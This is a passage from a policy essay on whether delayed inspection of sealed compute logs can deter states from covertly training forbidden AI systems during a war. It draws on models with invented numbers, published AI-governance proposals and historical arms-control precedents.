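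Inspectors who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the world total, though it looked only for large sites. Large data centres are hard to conceal because they use so much power and stand out from ordinary buildings. Smaller facilities show these signs less clearly, and fewer people know about them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden facilities will be the first part of verification to fail as the computing power needed for a dangerous system falls. They have not studied deliberate concealment in depth and describe their estimates of it as very uncertain.

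War makes hidden chips harder to find. If inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. A war between A and B would probably interrupt that tracking. Afterwards, inspectors would have to account for chips that A bought, built, moved or lost during the fighting. A long war also gives a small facility more time to complete a large training run.

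A's leaders would choose whichever route was less likely to expose them. Suppose the logs would reveal 99 percent of forbidden runs on declared chips, and all other methods combined would reveal 30 percent of those on undeclared chips. A government with enough undeclared chips would use them, and *D* would be 0.3. With everything else in the earlier example unchanged, the penalty would then have to be about 23 times the gain instead of 8.5. Better logs would not lower that figure, but they would still force A to build and supply a second set of facilities and might limit what it could train there.

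After a war, inspectors would therefore depend heavily on evidence from outside the logs. Satellite images can point them to a site but may not show what happened there. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but could not tell what the vehicles were doing. In Iraq a defector supplied the decisive information, and in Germany some citizens reported violations to the inspectors. The people who ran a secret data centre might also come forward after a war, especially if the government that employed them had fallen, but neither A's leaders nor B could be sure in advance whether they would.

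### What a missing log proves

A may also say that its logs no longer exist. If a war destroys the records of 30 percent of honest states, while 90 percent of cheating states lose or destroy theirs, a missing log is clearly suspicious, but how suspicious depends on how common cheating was.

Suppose, again using invented rates, that 20 of 100 states cheated, and that 18 of the cheaters and 24 of the 80 honest states have no logs. Of the 42 states with missing logs, 18 cheated, or about 43 percent. A missing log therefore roughly doubles the probability that a state cheated, but the state is still more likely to be honest than not. If the war destroyed the logs of only 5 percent of honest states, a missing log would mean an 82 percent chance of cheating. If it destroyed the logs of 60 percent, the chance would be 27 percent, not much above the original 20.

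Inspectors need a rule for such cases, and A's leaders will take that rule into account during the war. The table compares four possibilities, assuming that a surviving log always shows correctly whether a state cheated and that a penalty is certain and immediate. The last column allows for the risk of a false conviction, as before.

| Treatment of a missing log | Cheaters condemned, out of 20 | Honest states condemned, out of 80 | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
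|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Presume a violation | 20 | 24 | 1.4 |
| Investigate further, with good evidence | 12.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Investigate further, with poor evidence | 5.6 | 1.2 | 3.8 |

Presuming a violation whenever logs are missing would deter cheating far more strongly than ignoring the missing logs, which would reward any cheater who destroyed them. It would also encourage honest states to keep several copies in different places. But more than half of the states found in violation under this rule would be innocent. A government that expected a 30 percent chance of being punished despite complying might well refuse to sign the agreement, or refuse to let inspectors in after the war.

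The presumption would also give B a reason to bomb A's archives, because destroying the evidence of A's innocence could get A condemned. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA made a related complaint, saying that holding Iran responsible for the disruption of monitoring would mean blaming the victim instead of the aggressor, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran has an obvious interest in this argument, but the argument would apply equally to an honest state.

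Inferring a violation from obstruction has had mixed results. The Allied commission in Germany treated obstruction as strong presumptive evidence of a violation, and it did find hidden weapons, including about 113,000 unfinished rifle barrels in one factory. The American government made a similar inference about Iraq and was wrong.

In the last two rows of the table, a missing log is grounds for further investigation. Inspectors would interview staff, examine the site and compare other records, such as electricity records. The third row shows the results if inspectors find evidence against 60 percent of the cheaters with missing logs and wrongly incriminate 5 percent of the honest states with missing logs. Investigation then deters almost as well as an outright presumption of guilt and condemns one-twentieth as many innocent states. In the fourth row, inspectors expose only 20 percent of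 those cheaters, and most of the advantage disappears. This approach therefore depends on witnesses and physical evidence that a war is likely to scatter.

The IAEA's position on Iran is a partial precedent. The agency has said that without reports and access it cannot conclude that Iran has kept its declared nuclear material out of weapons. This is not a finding that Iran diverted any. An AI inspectorate could likewise report that it was unable to verify a state's wartime conduct, which would be fairer than a false conviction. But if such a report had no consequences, A's leaders would have little reason to fear it.

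Inspectors should also consider why a log is missing. The daily hashes described earlier would show when a data centre stopped recording, and inspectors could compare that date with evidence of an air strike. It is harder to excuse files missing from an undamaged building or a refusal to admit inspectors. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, notes that under the nuclear rules a failure to submit to safeguards is itself non-compliance. An AI agreement could presume a violation in those two cases and require further evidence where bombs had destroyed the records. A refusal can still have an honest motive, as Iraq showed, so inspectors would need to offer a form of access that a frightened government could accept.

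## The cheater who wins the war and is never inspected

A rule for missing logs is useful only if somebody can make A hand over the logs it still has. If A's forbidden system wins the war, A can keep them shut, however well engineers sealed them. This objection to delayed inspection has four premises:

1. Covert AI work can give a state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it impose its terms on all rivals.
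2. It can do so before the war ends.
3. The leaders deciding whether to cheat believe this.
4. A victor can refuse inspection.

As in the base condition, the decision to cheat depends on the leaders' own estimates, so a government that wrongly expects a forbidden system to win the war will cheat as readily as one that expects this correctly. The advantage also doesn't have to be decisive against every country, because A can escape B's inspectors by beating B.

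### Letting cheating change who wins

The base case gave A's leaders a 50 percent chance of facing an inspection, whatever happened in the war. We can instead make that chance depend on the outcome. Let *h* be A's chance of outright victory if it honours the agreement, *c* its chance if it cheats, and *W* the value of victory compared with any other ending. Let *N* be the probability of an inspection if A does not win. Cheating then gains A (*c* − *h*) × *W* on average, and A risks a penalty only if it fails to win. The threat deters when

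(*c* − *h*) × *W* < (1 − *c*) × *N* × *D* × *P* × *d* × *L*

Detection, punishment and delay keep their base-case values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.59, and *N* is 0.625. If A complies, it has a 0.2 chance of victory, so its overall chance of inspection is 0.8 × 0.625, or 0.5, as before. These numbers are again invented.

| Chance of victory if A cheats | Gain from cheating, as a share of the value of victory | Chance of inspection | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the value of victory |
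|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 6.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.06 | 47 |

If cheating raises the chance of victory from 0.2 to 0.4, the penalty must exceed about 2.3 times the value of victory to deter cheating. If cheating raises the chance to 0.9, the penalty must exceed about 47 times that value. The gain is 3.5 times larger in the second case and the chance of inspection is six times smaller, and the two effects multiply. The threat of inspection is therefore weakest when cheating helps most, because a more effective weapon increases the gain from cheating and makes inspection less likely. Ordinary crime rarely works this way, since stealing a larger sum does not usually prevent the police from investigating.

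Better verification cannot fix this. Even if A faced certain inspection, detection and punishment whenever it failed to win, and its leaders did not discount the future, the penalty needed to deter cheating would still have to exceed (*c* − *h*)/(1 − *c*) times the value of victory. That is 7 times the value of victory when cheating raises the chance of winning to 0.9. Penalties presumably have a limit. If the worst available penalty would be about as bad for A's leaders as victory would be good, even perfect verification fails to deter cheating that lifts the chance of victory above 0.6. With the base-case values, deterrence fails at about 0.3.

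A state that is already winning is hard to deter even from minor cheating. If cheating would raise its chance of victory from 0.7 to 0.8, deterring it takes a penalty of 3.4 times the value of victory, whereas a penalty about equal to that value would deter the same ten-point gain from 0.2. A government close to defeat is also hard to deter if the AI system might rescue it. If the system would raise its chance of victory from 0.05 to 0.4, the penalty must be 4 times the value of victory, compared with 2.3 times for a state that goes from 0.2 to 0.4.

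The model treats stalemate and defeat as the same outcome, which probably makes delayed inspection look more effective than it is. A covert system that only turned a defeat into a stalemate would still help A, and a government that survives intact can often refuse inspectors, as Iran and Russia have shown.

### Whether AI could decide a war

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a widely discussed proposal for national strategy, argues that AI might be decisive and distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact, perhaps with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure or with a new generation of drones. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, for example through sensors that find hidden submarines, AI that locates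 mobile missile launchers, or missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. The paper also argues that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would speed up every later military invention, so its sole owner could be as overwhelming as the Spanish conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

These weapons are speculative. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) are not at all sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage even if it alone acquired powerful AI. A state with such an advantage could get its way in every sphere indefinitely. To gain one over a nuclear power, it would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a tolerable level, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. Patell and Guest cite a forthcoming analysis by Coates that finds this unlikely.

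Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is sceptical for a different reason. Lonergan treats AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a nuclear weapon, whose effects depend on how armed forces use it. Developing a system does not guarantee that an army will adopt it effectively. Some scholars Lonergan cites expect AI to help mainly with organisation, planning and logistics, without replacing human judgement in the confusion of battle.

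Both camps discuss a "fog of war machine", AI that produces elaborate deceptions, but draw opposite conclusions from it. Hendrycks and colleagues list it among possible superweapons because it could hide a state's intentions. Lonergan reports Edward Geist's argument that it could preserve nuclear deterrence, since an attacker who cannot tell real launchers from fake ones cannot be confident of destroying all the real ones. Both effects seem possible, and it is hard to predict which would dominate.

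The sceptics are more persuasive about a strategic monopoly than about the smaller advantage that A needs. A has to win one war, or at least end it strong enough to keep inspectors out. It does not have to disarm B completely or stay ahead for ever. A cyberweapon that cut B's electricity for a month might be enough. The arguments about surviving nuclear forces do not rule that out, though they do suggest that B would keep some bargaining power after losing.

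Leaders may still act on a possibility they consider unlikely. Suppose A's leaders think there is a 30 percent chance that the forbidden system would raise their odds of victory to 0.9 and a 70 percent chance that it would change nothing. Their average chance of victory is then 0.41, and deterring them takes a penalty of about 2.4 times the value of victory. If they put the chance that the system would help at 10 percent, a penalty of about two thirds of that value would be enough. Strong scepticism about the system therefore helps deterrence much more than mild doubt does.

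There is some evidence that governments take the possibility seriously. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts who treated the success of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from a private company, as a sign of American state power. This shows that the analysts were paying attention to AI, but not that they believed it wins wars. Lonergan concedes that if states generally expected a future system to bring an enormous strategic advantage, no threat might be able to dissuade them from developing it. Lonergan thinks it is more feasible to deter particular uses of military AI, but an agreement that limits training is meant to deter development.

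### How far a hidden project could get in peacetime

Even if AI could decide a war, A would have to build it in time. One of the more detailed estimates of how fast a secret project would move accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. *AI 2040* presents this policy, which it calls Plan A (unrelated to the invented power A), as a recommendation, not a prediction.

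Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises the argument that the largest data centres are hard to hide and that investigators could trace most other chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. By the scenario's estimates, the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5 percent and used them to train the most dangerous military AI it could, it would need somewhat more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage.

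In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them do AI research. By the scenario's estimate, a government could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it competently.

The project is slow because it has so few chips. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) warns of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress speeds up as the systems get better. Its best guess is that a tenfold cut in research computing makes such an explosion about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. It estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. If the same relationship holds over that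 wider range, an explosion that might have taken a leading company one year would take the secret project about 14, or between 6 and 22 at the ends of the interval.

This arithmetic fits the "more than a decade" estimate, but its assumptions are uncertain. Larsen says that many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially unsure. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving today. A large breakthrough in efficiency would help a small hidden project most, and the estimate assumes that such breakthroughs are rare.

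Plan A is also designed to slow down cheaters. It lets computing power grow while restricting new algorithms, partly because a secret project could copy leaked software but not chips. Plan A estimates a chance of around 10 percent that a secret project would develop AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. It estimates that the deal itself is about five times as likely to collapse or badly degrade in that period. A war between the parties is one of the more obvious ways that could happen.

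### Why war changes the estimate

In peacetime, a cheater can use only the chips it has hidden, because inspectors are watching the rest. Once the inspectors leave, the cheater can use all of its chips.

In the running example, A has declared 100,000 chips. If it had hidden another 1,500, or 1.5 percent as many, those chips would need a little over two years to complete a training run at the agreed limit, about as long as the war lasts. The declared chips could do it in twelve days.

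The same change greatly alters the Plan A figures. Suppose a belligerent held a fifth of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents and moved all of them to forbidden research when war broke out. It would have 80 times the hidden project's computing power, and an explosion that would have taken 14 years would take less than six months. If bombing destroyed half of the chips in the first week, it would take about ten months. These figures extrapolate a long way from a rough estimate and are not forecasts, but they suggest that the ten-year delay comes almost entirely from the inspections that a war would end.

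A long period of compliance makes the problem worse. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) points out that under Plan A the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while governments hold back the software. On Forethought's figures, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040. The state that broke the agreement could also use banned techniques immediately, because companies would have had to publish them.

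Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes one of the strongest objections to expecting an explosion of this kind, which is that AI research requires experiments that use a lot of computing power, so better algorithms alone might eventually stop speeding it up. If that is right, a secret project with few chips is even less threatening than Plan A assumes. This is less reassuring to B in a war, though, because A would gain a lot of computing power by taking over its own declared chips. Progress might still stall later, but possibly not until the war was over.

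To win with a trained system, A would also have to turn the system's work into weapons or cyberattacks, test them, and get its armed forces to use them. Wartime governments can do this quickly, but Lonergan's distinction between development and adoption is a good reason to doubt that a few months of research would always be enough. In a discussion of the scenario on the AI Futures Project's announcement page, one commenter argued that a state with a secret AI would normally need a large build-up of robots, drones and computing power before it could defeat anyone. The commenter was thinking of a world that had dismantled its advanced chip industry, where rivals would notice the build-up and bomb it. In a war, the build-up would not stand out, because both sides would already be building drones as fast as they can.

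However, B is also free to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance by degrading training runs through cyberattacks or by bombing data centres. In peacetime that would be a grave escalation, but in a war A's largest data centres and the power plants that supply them might be targets from the first day. If B can destroy them faster than A can use them, A never gets its advantage. Whether B does so would depend partly on distance, air defences and fear of retaliation against its own data centres, so the argument that war frees A's declared chips is much stronger if A's territory is hard to reach.

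Plan A tries to solve this problem in advance through "mutually assured compute destruction". According to Forethought, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, each within easy reach of the other's forces. Each country's chips would run only while the other kept sending them encrypted messages. If either side broke the deal, the other would stop the messages and destroy the data centres.

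Forethought doubts that the victim of a breach would carry out the threat. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own in return, along with many of its factories and robots, and the cheater might already have copied its system elsewhere. Yet hesitating for even a few days could be fatal. A war might reduce that hesitation, because the two countries would already be attacking each other. If each destroyed the other's data centres at the start, neither could use its declared chips, and there would be little left for sealed logs to record. But Plan A also lets each country store some chips beyond its rival's reach. Forethought calculates that after mutual destruction, China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth. A government in China's position might therefore reject the arrangement, since the prospect of mutual destruction might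 do little to deter its rival.

### Why a confident cheater may ignore the logs

A cautious cheater would avoid declared chips, since the detection rates assumed earlier are 99 percent on those chips and 30 percent on undeclared ones. The use of declared chips therefore does not clearly favor delayed inspection, even though the logs cover them.

A cheater that expects to win might use its declared chips instead. Suppose the hidden chips would raise A's chance of victory only from 0.2 to 0.25, and the declared ones would raise it to 0.9. If A uses the hidden chips, it fails to win 75 percent of the time, and inspectors find the violation in 14 percent of all cases (0.75 × 0.625 × 0.3). If it uses the declared chips, it fails to win only 10 percent of the time, and inspectors find the violation in 6 percent of all cases (0.1 × 0.625 × 0.99). A is therefore less likely to be caught using the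 declared chips, even though they record everything, because it is more likely to win the war with them.

This reversal depends on A's confidence. If the declared chips raised A's chance of victory only to 0.5, inspectors would find the violation in 31 percent of all cases. A's leaders would then weigh a larger gain against a much larger risk of exposure. Sealed logs can therefore still help deter a government that thinks AI would be useful in the war but not decide it.

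### How often a belligerent escapes inspection

The example assumes that an honest A has a 20 percent chance of outright victory. Outright victory is only one of the ways wars between states end. The Allies occupied Germany and Japan in 1945, and American-led forces occupied Iraq in 2003, but the Korean War stopped with an armistice in 1953 and the Iran–Iraq War with a ceasefire in 1988. No nuclear-armed state has yet been totally defeated and occupied in a war, so the cases of total defeat may be a poor guide to a war between two nuclear powers.

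Knowing how often past wars ended in total victory would also be of limited help in judging whether inspection deters cheating. If cheating raises A's chance of victory to 90 percent, the penalty needed to deter it is 54 times the value of victory when an honest A had a 10 percent chance, and 27 times when it had a 50 percent chance. Deterrence fails in either case. Whether it can work depends far more on how AI would change the odds, which past wars cannot show.

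A settlement does not guarantee an inspection either. If a war ends in a ceasefire between intact governments, a 30 percent chance of inspection may be more realistic than the 62.5 percent in the example. The penalty needed to deter cheating that raises A's chance of victory to 0.4 would then be 4.7 times the value of victory instead of 2.3. A state that can refuse inspection after a draw has less need to win outright to avoid it, so the objection about victors extends to any government that survives the war.

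### Who could still inspect a victor

After a state wins a war, its allies, neutral countries or the defeated rival might still demand to see its logs. If A's chance of victory after cheating is 0.9 and there is a 10 percent chance that others could inspect it after a victory, the penalty needed to deter cheating falls from 47 to 19 times the value of victory. At 25 percent, it falls to 10 times, which is still enormous. These figures also assume that a victor found guilty would be as likely to face punishment as anyone else, which is doubtful.

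Third countries might be able to see some of the evidence without A's permission. Daley notes that a real agreement between the United States and China would depend on other states that host relevant chips, cloud services and training capacity. If A ran part of its forbidden work in a neutral country, that country could open the records held there. A could avoid this by keeping the work at home, but it would then have fewer chips.

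Neutrals and allies might also have economic leverage. According to Astral Codex Ten, the few companies and factories that design and make advanced AI chips are in the United States, China or countries closely tied to one of them. If A won the war but still needed chips or machinery from abroad, its suppliers could make deliveries conditional on an inspection. But they would have to agree among themselves and accept the loss of a powerful customer. A victor that controlled the factories would not face this pressure.

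A's wartime allies are harder to predict. They might fear a partner with a secret and possibly decisive weapon, but they might also have benefited from it, and an ally that owed its survival to A's forbidden system would find it awkward to demand that A account for it. States seldom submit to the inspections they impose on those they defeat. The commissions created at Versailles, for example, inspected Germany, not the Allies.

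The defeated rival, B, has the strongest motive to demand an inspection but may have the least power to force one. Its power would depend largely on which kind of advantage A obtained. If A had what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance, B would still have nuclear weapons and could refuse to sign a peace treaty until A opened its logs. But B would probably have more pressing demands, such as the return of territory or prisoners, and might trade inspection away for them. If A had a strategic monopoly, it could ignore any demand B made.

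The pressure on A to accept inspection may partly return over time. Patell and Guest observe that rivals might expect an AI advantage to be temporary, because they could catch up or gain an advantage elsewhere. If A's leaders expected to need other governments' cooperation in ten years, they might accept an inspection to protect their reputation. But this depends on repeated dealings in which other states can respond to a broken promise, and a lasting decisive advantage would remove their chance to respond.

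A new government, a court or an opposition party inside A could also press to find out what had happened. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Voters elsewhere probably wouldn't punish theirs either after a victory.

The claim that a victor can refuse inspection seems right for a victor with a strategic monopoly but too strong for most others. Third parties could make exposure possible after an ordinary victory, but they would have trouble making it likely enough to deter a government that expected AI to raise its chance of victory to 0.8 or 0.9.

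### Who would agree to this, and who would race

A government that expected a forbidden system to win its wars might never have signed the agreement. Daley argues that if a large enough lead in frontier AI would last and be decisive, the leading state has no incentive to accept monitoring, though the trailing state might welcome it. Limited monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead would last.

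This partly answers the objection. States that install sealed logs show that they probably do not expect AI to give them lasting dominance. For such states, cheating may be closer to the cases near the top of the table, where an ordinary penalty might still deter it.

The protection may not last through the war, because people and circumstances change. Patell and Guest describe a "type shift" problem, in which a state's intentions change after it makes a promise, either because new leaders take over or because the old ones change their aims. They suggest that dominance may become more tempting as it comes within reach. Three years after signing in good faith, a government could be losing a war with 100,000 chips at its disposal and better estimates of what they could do, and its earlier good faith would be weak evidence of what it would do then.

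A's leaders might also be mistaken to race even if no inspector ever came. Katzke and Futerman (2025), whom Patell and Guest cite on the risk of preventive war and on the option of not developing superintelligence at all, argue that racing for a decisive lead is self-defeating. The race is attractive because states believe the winner will dominate. Rivals who share that belief have reason to attack before they lose, so a state that races for security may provoke the attack it fears. It may also lose control of the system it builds, in which case its lead benefits nobody.

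Past leaders have considered attacks of this kind but have not always carried them out. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes against the Soviet Union and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though neither attack happened. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree sharply about how likely a preventive war over AI would be, and that Hendrycks and colleagues are near the high end.

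Once A and B are at war, the danger of provoking an attack restrains A less than in peacetime, because B is already attacking. A still risks escalation. If B discovered the project and believed that it was about to lose everything, it might use weapons it had held back, including nuclear ones. That risk could deter A more effectively than the prospect of a postwar inspection, since the loss would come immediately and would not depend on A's defeat. But B would have to discover the project during the war, and it cannot do that from sealed logs.

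## What penalty would follow exposure

Suppose A doesn't win the war and hands over its logs, and B's inspectors find the forbidden training run. Deterrence then depends on the chance that anyone punishes A (*P*) and on how much the punishment hurts (*L*). Ikle argued in 1960 that detection alone does not deter, and discussed four things a violator might fear: the reaction of world opinion, the political response of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. He returned to the problem in *After Detection* (1961), with a proposed nuclear test ban in mind. His list applies only by analogy to an AI violation discovered after a war, where all four consequences look weaker than in peacetime.

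### Ikle's four consequences after a war

Iklé wrote that "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*). By the time B's inspectors publish their findings, the training run may be two or three years old, and the public will already be angry about bombed cities and dead soldiers.

Ikle also thought the public had to see the evidence as authoritative and impartial, but B's inspectors would represent A's recent enemy. Even allies can be hard to convince. In the "yellow rain" affair, Roberts recalls, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to persuade many friendly governments. Roberts suspects that some of them found it more convenient to argue about the American evidence than to act on it. Sealed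 logs would help because anyone could check them against the published hashes, but only specialists could judge what the chips had been computing.

The injured country's political response would mostly be sanctions. Ikle expected these to impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also expected the injured country to hold back if punishing the violation endangered policies it cared about more. After a war, B has probably already cut off trade with A, frozen its assets and expelled its diplomats, so it has little left to take away. It can refuse to lift these measures, but then the punishment becomes one more demand in the peace talks.

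Other countries could add sanctions. Roberts observes that governments seldom punish cheating that doesn't threaten them. In the 1990s, for example, Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states in Iraq's. A forbidden AI system might worry more governments, since it could attack computer networks anywhere.

Restoration means that the injured country does what it would have done without an agreement, such as resuming its own nuclear tests. Ikle thought this a poor deterrent because a cheater gains if it escapes detection and loses nothing, compared with having no treaty, if it is caught. A would be better off than without a treaty even if caught, because B would have to restart its AI programme after years of restraint and bombing, while A would already have a working system.

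Ikle put more hope in measures that go beyond restoration. If B answered a violation by arming so heavily that A ended up weaker than before, A would have something to fear. He called this a "double sacrifice" for the injured country, which must spend more on defence and also risk a fiercer arms race. After a war, B may not have the money. And if B signed the agreement because it considered advanced AI dangerous, racing A as a punishment would expose B to that danger. Roberts makes the same point about germ weapons, arguing that the United States was not going to answer Russian violations by rebuilding the arsenal it gave up in 1969. B would do better to choose a different kind of penalty, such as a chip embargo.

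### Why B cannot take the system back

After 1918 the Allies could cut up German cannons, but A's forbidden system is a file that people can copy undetected. Even a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a wallet-sized drive. A could delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another in a safe.

Deleting every copy would leave the knowledge behind. A's engineers would remember which methods worked and which failed, so they could build a second system with fewer experiments. The army would keep any weapon designs the system had produced and any list of weaknesses it had found in B's networks. Similarly, members of the Japanese army's germ-warfare organisation tried to destroy the evidence of their experiments in 1945, but two years later American officers could still buy the results from the doctors who had done the work.

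B can take away chips. A single copy of a large model runs on a small number of them, but running many thousands of copies, or training a successor, requires a data centre. Inspectors can also count chips, unlike files. A workable form of restoration would therefore cap A's computing power for some years without trying to recover the model. This would limit what A could do next, but not reverse anything A had gained from the system during the war.

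B could also demand a copy of the model. That would make the two sides more equal, but two states would then have a system that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

### What exposure has cost violators

The consequences of exposure have varied widely across past violations. These cases are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate *P*.

| Violation | Exposure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
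| Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran | During the war, by UN specialists | Condemnations and a call for export controls |
| Soviet biological weapons programme | From 1989, by defectors | Private protests, then negotiations |
| Experiments on prisoners by Japan's Unit 731 | After the war, by American and Soviet investigators | Immunity and cash from the United States; prison for some in China and the Soviet Union |
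| German submarine attacks on neutral ships | After the war, at the Nuremberg trial | No addition to Admiral Dönitz's sentence |
| Iraq's banned weapons programmes | From 1991, by inspectors and a defector | Trade sanctions until 2003 |
| Iran's secret nuclear programme | In 2002, by an opposition group | UN sanctions from 2006 until a deal in 2015 |

Iraq's chemical attacks are the hardest case for the view that exposure brings punishment, because the exposure was prompt, repeated and official. Iraq and Iran had both joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. In *Resolution 582* (1986), the UN Security Council deplored the use of chemical weapons but did not say who had used them. A month later its members named Iraqi forces, after specialists sent by the Secretary-General unanimously found that Iraq had used such weapons many times. This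 was at least the Council's third statement on the subject in three years. In response to another unanimous finding, the members again expressed dismay in a *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1987).

In March 1988 Iraqi forces killed at least 3,200 people with gas in the town of Halabja. By May the specialists were reporting that the attacks had intensified. *Security Council resolution 612* (1988) condemned the use of chemical weapons, called for controls on exports of the ingredients and said the Council expected "both sides" to refrain from using them. It imposed no sanctions. After the ceasefire in August, *Security Council resolution 620* (1988) condemned attacks made in defiance of the earlier resolution and encouraged the Secretary-General to investigate future allegations promptly.

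The Council may have held back partly because Iraq was willing to accept an immediate ceasefire, as members noted in the March 1986 statement that condemned Iraq. The Council wanted the war to end, and sanctions against the side that was ready to stop fighting would not obviously have helped. B would face the same choice between punishing A and ending the war if it learned of A's violation while the two were negotiating peace.

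Competing aims also protected the Soviet Union, which secretly developed biological weapons after joining a treaty that banned them from 1975 onward. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the treaty had no formal inspection process, so the programme stayed hidden until defectors exposed it. Britain and the United States first raised the matter privately. They were negotiating arms cuts and German reunification with Moscow at the time, and had obvious reasons to avoid a public quarrel. They later set up a three-way process with Russia to secure compliance, but Roberts still listed doubts about Russia in 2001. According to Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the treaties on these weapons have no real means of enforcement and depend largely on trust.

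The judges at Nuremberg found that Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines and later its navy, had broken the rules of submarine warfare by having neutral ships sunk without warning. But they did not base his sentence on those breaches. As reasons, they cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and the American Admiral Nimitz's statement that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. Dönitz served ten years for other crimes.

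The Allies had won completely and controlled the court, yet their own conduct still made this charge awkward. A and B would be in a weaker position to judge each other. If both sets of logs showed forbidden training runs, the most likely outcome is that neither government would punish the other. A government that already suspects its enemy of cheating can foresee this, so in the earlier example the penalty needed to deter such a government roughly doubled.

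### When the inspector wants what it finds

Unit 731 was a Japanese germ-warfare unit in occupied China whose doctors deliberately infected prisoners. After the war, its commander, Shiro Ishii, and most of its senior staff were in American hands. An Army task force concluded that the value of the unit's data would "far outweigh" that of prosecuting its members, according to the bioethics news site BioEdge. The United States gave them immunity. *New Facts about US Payoff to Japan's Biological Warfare Unit 731* (Tsuneishi, 2006) reports from declassified records that American military intelligence also paid the doctors from a secret fund. In a 1947 memo quoted by the History News Network, the chief of military intelligence called these payments "a mere pittance" for the results of 20 years of research.

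The data may not have been worth what the United States gave in exchange. Norbert Fell, the American specialist who ran the investigation, considered the human results fragmentary because the experiments had used too few subjects to support statistical conclusions. Tsuneishi argues that intelligence officers praised the results anyway because Washington was threatening to restrict the secret fund and they wanted to show that it was useful. Other members of the unit had less to offer or were less lucky. Some spent up to 11 years in Chinese and Soviet prisons, according to *Cultural context in medical ethics*.

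B would face a similar temptation, because A's forbidden system and the methods behind it might be the most valuable things B could obtain from the peace. B's intelligence services would probably estimate their value, and could easily advise B's leaders to drop the punishment in return for the system. If A's leaders expect such an offer, they will expect more leniency for a better system. The threat of exposure would then be weakest against the most capable systems, which B would most want to deter A from building, even if A loses the war.

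### When the penalties were heavy

Iraq was eventually punished heavily for a different offence, its invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. The Security Council imposed sweeping economic sanctions four days after the invasion, and kept them in place after Iraq's defeat to enforce disarmament. Iraq also had to compensate victims of the invasion out of its oil revenue. It finished paying the total of about $52 billion in 2022.

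Sanctions, inspections and the threat of force had together led Iraq to suspend its weapons programmes by 2001. Roberts, writing that year, could not have known this and counted Iraq as a failure because years of pressure did not seem to have restored compliance.

The sanctions also became harder to sustain. Roberts describes how some permanent members of the Security Council put resuming oil trade with Iraq ahead of disarmament. American leaders meanwhile hinted that sanctions would stay until Saddam Hussein fell, even if inspectors found no banned weapons. Such hints give a leader little reason to comply if he comes to expect punishment either way.

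The lesson from Iran is similar. Wasil and colleagues recount that an opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, years after it began. UN sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and extensive inspections in exchange for relief. This is probably the best precedent for delayed inspection, since a late discovery led to a heavy penalty that changed Iran's behaviour for a time. But in 2018 the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually stopped complying.

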